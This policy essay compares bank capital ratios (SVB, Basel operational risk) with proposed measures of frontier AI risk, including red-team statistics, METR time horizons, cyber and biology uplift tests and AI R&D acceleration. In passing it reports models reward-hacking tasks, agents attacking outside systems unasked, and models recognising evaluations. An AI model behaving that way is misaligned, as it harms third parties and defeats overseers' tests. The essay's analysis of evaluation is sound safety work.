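SVB's depositors tried to take out more than 85% of their money in two days, whereas the Basel liquidity ratio assumes that companies withdraw 40% of their ordinary uninsured deposits in a month. Russo (2023), then the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argues that the older liquidity rule would not have saved SVB, because the bank would have needed a ratio of about 200% to survive the run. The figures support this, since SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets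 to meet the full requirement in February, and customers tried to withdraw ten times that amount.

The Federal Reserve argues that the rule could have changed SVB's behavior in the months before the run. SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, and it might have kept more cash or bought different bonds to avoid reporting a shortfall. Nobody can test that, but it is more plausible than the rule helping SVB survive the withdrawals of March 9 and 10.

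### Operational risk

Operational risk, a category used by bank regulators, is a closer comparison with AI than mortgages and bonds, which have market prices and long records. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines it as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, hacking, power failures, defective products, errors in models, and the fines and settlements that follow misconduct. Most of these losses are small, but a rare disaster can cost more than all the others combined.

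Under earlier rules, a bank could, with its supervisor's permission, use the Advanced Measurement Approach to set its own capital requirement for these losses. It had to estimate its total loss in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. A typical model estimated how many losses the bank would suffer in a year and how large each might be, then simulated many thousands of years. Banks supplemented their own records with other banks' losses and experts' opinions about hypothetical disasters.

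Ten years of records have only about a 1% chance of including a once-in-a-thousand-years event, so a bank has to extrapolate from much smaller losses. Suppose it has had 100 losses of more than $1 million in ten years, and three of them exceeded $10 million. If it assumes that 3% of losses above $10 million would exceed $100 million, and that the same pattern continues for larger losses, it would estimate the once-in-a-thousand-years loss at about $420 million. If six of the 100 losses had exceeded $10 million, the same method would give about $1.9 billion. Three more losses above $10 million, which could easily be chance, would more than quadruple the estimate. The bank also can't check whether the pattern continues beyond the losses it has seen.

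The Basel Committee (2016) proposed that banks should no longer use their own models to calculate capital for operational risk. It considered the modelling "unduly complex" and found that the models had produced excessive variation between banks and left some with too little capital. The accompanying consultation, *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), added that the lack of comparability had eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios generally. Fines for misconduct were especially hard to predict from a bank's internal records. The final reforms of 2017 removed the option to use these models.

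The replacement starts with a business indicator, which adds up several kinds of income and expense from the bank's accounts, averaged over three years. The required capital is 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €35 billion, that comes to €5.37 billion. The bank then adjusts the result for its own losses:

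capital = size-based amount × loss multiplier

loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ size-based amount)^0.8)

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718, which makes the multiplier exactly 1 when the loss component equals the size-based amount. The effect on the example bank is:

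| Average annual losses | Loss multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
| €358 million | 1.00 | €5.4 billion |
| €716 million | 1.24 | €6.7 billion |

The formula mostly measures how much business a bank does, on the assumption that a larger bank has more that can go wrong. It isn't a forecast of the worst year in a thousand. A bank with no losses for ten years must still hold more than half of the size-based amount of capital. If a bank's average losses double from €358 million a year, its requirement rises by only about a quarter.

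For many banks the loss record has no effect. Banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less normally ignore it, and so do banks without at least five years of good data. A national regulator can also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank in the country. Two banks of the same size would then need the same capital even if one had far better controls. The regulators may have given up some accuracy so that every bank would calculate the number in the same way.

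An AI company could already calculate something like the business indicator from its revenue or its use of computing power, but it would have the same weakness as the computing thresholds in AI proposals. The loss multiplier would be harder to copy. It counts only money the bank itself has lost, including fines and settlements, so a near-disaster that cost nothing would leave it unchanged.

### What the ratios still achieve

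Past bank failures suggest that banks with more equity survive more often. Berger and Bouwman (2013), in *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?*, studied US banks from 1984 to 2010. Small banks with more capital were more likely to survive, both in crises and in normal times. For medium-sized and large banks, capital helped mainly during banking crises. Some of this may be due to cautious managers, who tend to keep more equity and also make safer loans.

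Capital ratios seem to be much better at showing how much damage a banking system can take than at predicting a crisis. In *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), Jordà, Richter, Schularick and colleagues examined the banking systems of 17 countries from 1870 onwards and found that capital ratios had no value as a warning of a crisis, but that countries whose banks had more capital recovered faster afterwards.

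Regulators have acted on that first use. When the Federal Reserve (2026) announced proposals to reduce requirements, it said that capital would remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis. That capital gives some protection even against risks that the weights miss, because equity can absorb losses that nobody predicted.

A flawed ratio also forces a bank to publish the figures behind it. Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the Senate Banking Committee after SVB's collapse, argued that the bank's routine regulatory filings made its precarious condition obvious. The filings were enough to show, without a stress test or a liquidity ratio, that it was probably insolvent at market prices. Some investors did see this and had been increasing their bets against the shares since April 2022, and that June an internal Federal Reserve report listed SVB among the banks with the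 largest unrecognised losses relative to capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

Most people who could have read the filings did not draw that conclusion. A week before the run, 23 of the 24 analysts covering the company's shares rated them "buy" or "hold", and its credit ratings had not changed in years. The official ratio may have reassured them. After the 2023 failures, the Basel Committee warned that fixed rules can give supervisors and the public "false comfort" and discourage supervisors from acting until a bank breaches one.

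Automatic triggers are meant to work without anyone having to notice a danger and have the confidence to act. They failed at SVB because the capital ratio left out most of the losses. If it had included them all, SVB would have been at least significantly undercapitalized by the end of 2022, ten weeks before the run, and its regulators would have had to intervene. An order to raise capital might also have frightened depositors, as the bank's own announcement did in March 2023. But the ratio would have been falling throughout 2022, and the first restrictions would have applied while the shortfall was still small enough for new shareholders to cover.

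## What a capital ratio needs that frontier AI lacks

SVB's capital ratio misled people, but investigators could later recalculate it with the missing losses included, because banks measure everything in money and publish audited accounts. Banking also has long records of past losses, assets that mostly change slowly, market prices, and a buffer that absorbs losses. Frontier AI lacks some of these entirely and lacks others only partly or temporarily.

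Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes Basel-style buffers for AI developers but lists four ways the comparison with banks fails. AI has no accounting identity to audit, no market that continually reprices a developer's risk and no lender of last resort, and it changes much faster than banking.

### A common unit

A bank can add a loss on mortgages to a loss from fraud and subtract both from its equity because all three are measured in dollars.

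The harms people fear from AI include deaths, power cuts and stolen data, which are harder to add up than financial losses. California's Senate Bill 53 offers a partial common unit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says the law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Dividing the second figure by the first gives $20 million per death, although the law uses the figures only as a threshold. Government agencies also put a money value on lives when they weigh the cost of safety rules, so a common unit for harm from AI partly exists.

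Protection is harder to measure in deaths than harm is. A developer relies mainly on safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and an analyst can't subtract deaths from a filter the way a bank subtracts losses from its capital. The analyst could estimate how many deaths the filter prevents, but only with the same probabilities that are missing for harm.

### Accounts that outsiders can check

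A bank funds every dollar of its assets with either borrowed money or equity, so the two sides of its balance sheet must match. An auditor can also ask borrowers and depositors to confirm what they owe or are owed. Mehta points out that there is no such accounting identity for an AI model's capability. If a developer understates what its model can do, this creates no mismatch in its books.

Outsiders can still check some things, for instance by rerunning a developer's tests, but the published figures give them little to start from. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) covers tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Developers already have these numbers and could publish them with almost no extra work.

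AI therefore has some auditable records and could have better ones soon. Mehta notes that banks spent decades building regulatory reporting before officials could measure how closely the largest banks were connected. But better reporting would not give AI an equivalent of the balance sheet.

### A record of past losses

Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 similar loans have defaulted, which gives an estimated default rate of 1%. If the defaults are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the probability of another, chance alone moves the count by about 10 (the square root of 100). Twice that in either direction gives a 95% range of 80 to 120 defaults, so the bank knows its default rate to within about 20%.

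A developer whose model has never helped anyone make a biological weapon has nothing to count. If the probability of a harmful result is p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up very slightly. Some results are:

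| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The second row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the third is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed. A model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would still complete AdvBench without a failure about 95% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a study of software testing, puts the number of runs without a failure needed to support a limit of one in a billion at roughly three billion. Even a limit of one in a million would not be especially strict, because a service that answered a billion requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

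Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless. About 300 trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1%, so developers can already build something like a loss history for common harms. A skilled attacker can also provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. But someone has to establish the 90% by trying the method on a model known to be dangerous, and developers almost never report that figure. The result is also better evidence of whether a model can do harm than of how often it would.

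Banks have the same difficulty with borrowers that rarely default, such as governments and other banks. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) considers 800 borrowers in three grades, none of which has defaulted. If the best grade is at least as safe as the others, all 800 borrowers count as evidence about it, and the upper limit on its default probability is 0.37%. Only the worst grade's own 300 borrowers count as evidence about that grade, so its limit is 0.99%. When Pluto and Tasche allow for borrowers' tendency to default together, the worst grade's limit rises to 2.78%.

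These limits also depend on the confidence level a supervisor requires. With independent defaults, the best grade's limit is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Two people who agree on all the evidence can still report figures nearly ten times apart unless they first agree on a confidence level.

### Trials that are neither independent nor representative

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is a fresh, random draw from the situations the model will face. AI tests rarely come close.

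Test writers often produce many versions of a prompt from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 2%.

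Kaur found a real example in the disclosures for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. A reader can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per answer, which is what users receive. For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled answers failed, so the five answers were clearly not independent.

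Failures are also not independent after release. Every copy of a model has the same learned parameters, so a flaw that an attacker finds in one copy is present in all of them. Loan defaults are less closely linked, because most borrowers keep paying even in a recession that makes many default together.

Test prompts also don't resemble what people actually ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers ask, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests to compare them with. Attackers also keep changing their approach until something works, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

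Without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test record puts no limit on the real failure rate, because all the harm could come from requests that the test left out. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), statistical certificates for AI agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

AI lacks part of the loss history that a capital ratio needs. Developers can collect data on frequent, minor failures, but they have none on catastrophes, and collecting enough would require society to suffer many of them.

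### Assets that change slowly

A bank's old records stay useful because companies that borrow this year are usually much like those that borrowed five years ago, but even a bank's customers can change. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Michael Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, recalls that before SVB's collapse banks sorted deposits into categories such as retail and wholesale. Depositors had changed, and in the run, the category that mattered was uninsured deposits.

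Mehta puts AI's cycles at weeks to quarters, compared with several years for bank credit. Each new model has different parameters, so its predecessor's clean record does not carry over and the count of trials starts again. Smaller changes can matter too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, treats a robot as a different system for testing if engineers change how often its controller acts or how much past input it receives. Giving an AI agent new tools could make a similar difference.

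Three million short questions might be manageable, but if each trial were an eight-hour task for an agent, the full set would take 24 million hours. Ten thousand agents working around the clock would need 100 days, and by then the developer might well have a new model. Some of the old evidence may carry over if the two models are similar, but developers would have to assume how much. For now, AI lacks the long record on a stable model that a capital ratio needs. Developers could build up longer records on each model if progress slowed.

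### Market prices

Investors and lenders can lose money if a bank fails, so they have a reason to question its figures. Mehta sees no comparable way for outsiders to continuously reprice an AI developer's risk. Some frontier developers belong to listed companies, and others could go public. But because a share price reflects expected profits, it would fall at the prospect of a disaster only as far as investors expected the company to pay for the damage or lose business.

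AI therefore has this check only in part, and new share listings would add little to it unless developers were liable for more of the harm. The check is also limited for banks. In a November 2025 speech, Governor Michael Barr said that market discipline alone does not stop banks from taking excessive risks (Federal Reserve, 2025).

### A buffer that pays

An AI developer's equity could pay for financial losses up to a limit, as a bank's does, but it could not reverse deaths or bring a system back under control.

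Banks also have a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to them when they run short of cash. After SVB failed, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC put together emergency measures that weekend to keep the panic from spreading. Mehta writes that no equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that spreads. Such a backstop is the only precondition that AI lacks entirely, at least for the worst harms. Bank regulators can accept a rough measure partly because they can still act after it fails. An AI supervisor would have far fewer options if an equally rough measure failed.

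### Harms that nobody has listed

Everything so far assumes that people know what they are trying to count, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI they often do not. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and need only find out how often the drug causes it. Some of the worst harms from AI may be ones nobody has imagined yet, and nobody can assign a probability to an event they cannot describe. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but that a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings.

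A longer record would not solve this. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

Their remedy borrows from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed hypothetical attacks. One describes a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the time of day and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency commission similar stories about AI. In each round:

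1. The agency writes one detailed scenario.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost.
3. The agency combines these estimates with what real events have shown, publishes the result and starts again.

The expected annual loss is the sum of each scenario's yearly probability multiplied by its cost. If the underwriters give a scenario a 1% chance each year and a cost of $50 billion, it adds $500 million a year to the total. If an analyst who looked only at past events had a 40% chance of thinking of that scenario, their estimate would be too low by $300 million a year on average.

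The separation matters because a vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not write the story are freer to give the disaster a probability near zero.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge limits to this method. Writers may favour dramatic or familiar scenarios, and the total leaves out any harm that nobody thinks of. Nobody can check the underwriters' figures against a real disaster until one happens. Malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might prefer actions that humans had not imagined, so some scenarios might have to stay secret.

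The total is also hard to use as a ratio because it rises whenever the agency adds a plausible scenario, even if AI has become no more dangerous. Comparing two developers, or two years, would therefore require a fixed list of scenarios, which would bring back the original problem of what the list leaves out.

### Bank failure is not observable either

Bank regulators have to rely on proxy measures too, and they have never had a complete list of the ways a bank could fail. Banks' accounts are also opaque. Tarullo points out that an investor can see how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully it made the loans.

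Bank supervisors use capital ratios even though nobody can directly measure the danger a bank poses, so the lack of a direct measure of AI's danger does not by itself prevent supervisors from using a number for AI.

The reply has limited force, because a surrogate still needs evidence linking it to the outcome. Kaur draws the same lesson from medicine, where a proxy such as a blood test supports claims about a disease only if it predicts the disease in the patients concerned. Researchers have compared the capital of failed banks with that of surviving banks. No similar set of AI catastrophes exists, so nobody can check whether the developers with the best scores had fewer of them.

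Equity also absorbs losses even when the risk weights are wrong. A high score on an AI test has no such effect, so it provides no protection if it turns out not to track the danger.

Mehta considers the objection that ratios and buffers without the conditions they depend on would only look rigorous and so give false assurance. He answers that he is borrowing the function of the Basel rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises should test his proposed metrics before anyone relies on them. This is a reasonable way to develop the metrics, but it does not yet justify treating any of them as a capital ratio.

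### Five tests for a substitute

The following tests should apply to any substitute. The capital ratio itself fails some of them, so a measure for AI could also fail some and still be useful.

1. Two parties who measure the same system get the same result. Capital ratios based on banks' own models do not always pass. Mehta suggests written scoring rules that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way.

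2. The measure tracks harm. Jackson and colleagues call a model's capabilities a source of risk and not a risk in themselves, so a good measure should improve when a developer adds an effective safeguard, even if the model is as capable as before.

3. The measure is hard to game. Kaur notes that changing the scoring rule changes a model's measured failure rate without changing the model. Mehta would make developers publish their own figure next to a standardised one, so that outsiders could see any gap.

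4. The measure arrives in time. A figure that takes six months to produce is of little use if the developer replaces its models every three. Release may also be too late, because developers often use their most capable models internally first.

5. A particular reading leads to a set action. Capital thresholds already work this way for banks. For AI, the developer and the supervisor would have to settle the trigger and the response before they saw the result.

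## Evaluation results and capability thresholds

Capability evaluations are the obvious first candidate to stand in for capital and liquidity ratios, because developers already promise to act on some of the results. Developers can also run them before releasing a model, whereas nobody can count incidents until people are using it.

### How an evaluation is run

An evaluator first chooses tasks that stand in for a worrying ability, such as finding flaws in software. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. The evaluator sets a limit on time or computing power, runs each task several times and scores the results, often with a program that checks the answers. Many evaluators also pay people to attempt the same tasks to gauge how hard they are, since a score of 60% means little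 without that information.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how much work it takes to evaluate a model. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, then run the model six times on every task in a larger set, for about a thousand runs in all. They search the results for reward hacks, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. The runs should take about a day, but METR needs at least a week or two because the software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review the suspicious runs.

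### From a score to a trigger

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds in words, and then choose tests to check whether a model is close to reaching them. For biological weapons, the threshold might be the ability to give substantial help to someone with only basic scientific training.

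In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain how thresholds should work. A developer would pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection. For example, once a model could solve a certain share of hacking tasks, its filters would have to block a certain share of hacking requests. The developer would use a risk model to show why that much protection was enough, and would pause if it could not achieve it.

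In practice, a score is usually one input to a judgment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the report it published alongside the model, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for a task related to biological weapons. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its capability threshold, and released it with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

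This is a sensible way to use a noisy number, but it differs from a capital trigger. A bank whose common equity ratio falls to 4.4% is undercapitalized regardless of its regulator's judgment.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure in the field is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon so that researchers could put very weak and very strong models on one scale. It doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

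Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In one, which takes people about eight hours, the model has to rewrite parts of a trading program to run on graphics chips without changing what the program does, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

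probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks, which makes b about 0.86. The same curve gives:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 35 seconds |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
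| 50% | 2 hours |
| 10% | 26 hours |

The right success rate to use depends on the danger. A company that lets an agent run a payment system needs something like 99%. METR does not report a time horizon at that rate because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short. A criminal who can try again after each failure might be satisfied with 10%, but retrying does not help on every task. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

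The error bars are widest for the strongest models, because long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, the 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. With horizons doubling about every four months, growing from the bottom of that range to the top would take nearly 15 months. A trigger set at 24 hours would have fallen inside the interval, so nobody could have said whether the model had reached it.

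The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes the measure harder for a supervisor to use, because a supervisor has to decide about one model at a time.

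Difficulty also does not rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that for an AI, tasks that take people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the curve-fitting makes a steady trend almost inevitable, and that developers are training their models to do better at this kind of task. The point about training matters more for supervision, because a developer that had to stay under a limit could just as easily train for a lower score.

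A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

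The new tasks let METR keep measuring the best models for now, but perhaps not for long. If the trend continued for a year, they would manage tasks that take people ten weeks. METR would need ten weeks to time one person on one such task, unless it kept estimating the time instead.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did less well on them. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would choose a research project or a target.

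### Cyber tests

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Success is easy to check, but a real attack requires many such steps in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, therefore built simulated networks, including one in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a company's systems.

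*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models released over 18 months. With the same amount of computing, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 attack steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Using ten times as much computing improved the models' results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test. The researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

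A cyber score is incomplete without the budget used to test the model. A developer that spent little on testing could report a model as below a threshold, while an attacker who spent more could get better results from the same model. A supervisor could set one testing budget for every company, much as the Basel Committee set risk weights, but it would have to keep raising that budget as computing got cheaper.

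In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. One success is enough, however, if the threshold is whether a model can do something at all. But the simulated network had no defenders to notice the intrusion, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could have taken over a well-protected company's network.

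### Help for novices in biology

A model can answer difficult biology questions without being much help to a novice in a laboratory. Researchers measure how much it helps with controlled uplift studies. They randomly give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found little difference between novices with and without AI. The 153 participants attempted a series of practical tasks. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without, or about four people against five. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62,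 so AI might have been no help or might have more than doubled the chance.

The effect was much larger on problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The studies differed in participants and tasks, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that written advice does not replace hands-on practice. If so, a threshold based on written tests alone could overstate how much a model helps.

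Uplift studies also take a long time. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when developers already had newer models. A supervisor could have used the trial to check whether cheaper tests predicted practical success, but not to decide whether to allow the next release.

### How much AI research AI does

Developers also test whether AI can speed up AI research, because faster progress would leave less time to prepare safeguards for each new model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

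That result comes from a single task, and performance varies widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with measures of activity such as code written or experiments run, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

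Two reports from autumn 2026 appear to contradict each other. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

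Anthropic's figure is a share of work and Google's finding concerns the rate of progress, so both could be true of the same company. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, one job after another. All the work would then take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If AI took as long to do its share as people would have, there would be no speed-up. If AI also helped people with the other 74%, the speed-up could be much greater than 1.35 times.

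Google did publish one figure that looks more like Anthropic's. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the other 12% did not. But Google's figure counts code changes rather than units of research, and Claude could "lead" a project even if a person stepped in. A proper comparison would require the same raters to apply the same definitions to samples of work from both companies, and preferably the raters would not be either company's models.

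Capability indices allow a closer comparison because they combine the results of many tests into a single score, so researchers can see how fast it is rising. Google's internal index rose at a steady rate. Anthropic's has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). But the two indices may not contain the same tests, and Anthropic's figure depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

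The 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Even a clear numerical threshold left room for disagreement. The one in Anthropic's framework, as revised in July 2026, is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company did not believe its research had reached double speed. In a later stock-market filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research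 right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. METR estimates an overall speed-up of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, which is compatible with all three positions.

Cotra's essay also shows that the same company could truthfully report a "speed-up" of two or of roughly ten, depending on whether it measures the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of research labour. Part of AI progress comes from more computing power, so doubling the overall rate might require researchers to improve their methods two to three times as fast. If those improvements depend equally on labour and on experiments, their speed rises only with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

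Other developers set different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework put its highest level for AI self-improvement at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A developer that measured a threefold speed-up would be above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's highest level. OpenAI's lower level depended on whether a model helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and nobody can convert that into a multiple of speed.

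### Test scores and real danger

Tests can overstate what a model does in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the horizons from index scores, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, so the true gap could be smaller.

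The tests can also err in the opposite direction, as the cyber tests with larger computing budgets show. A supervisor cannot correct for both errors by subtracting a fixed margin, because the size of each error depends on the task and on who is using the model.

Even a perfectly accurate capability test would not measure risk. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the score then does not reflect how good those safeguards are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

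Most capability tests ask a model to do something and record whether it succeeds. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked outside systems although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI could have learned from a cyber score that its agents were able to do this, but not that they would. Alignment tests try to fill this gap by putting a model in a situation where it could deceive someone or exceed its authority, and recording what it does.

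### Models that recognise a test

Alignment tests work only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts drawn from both. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

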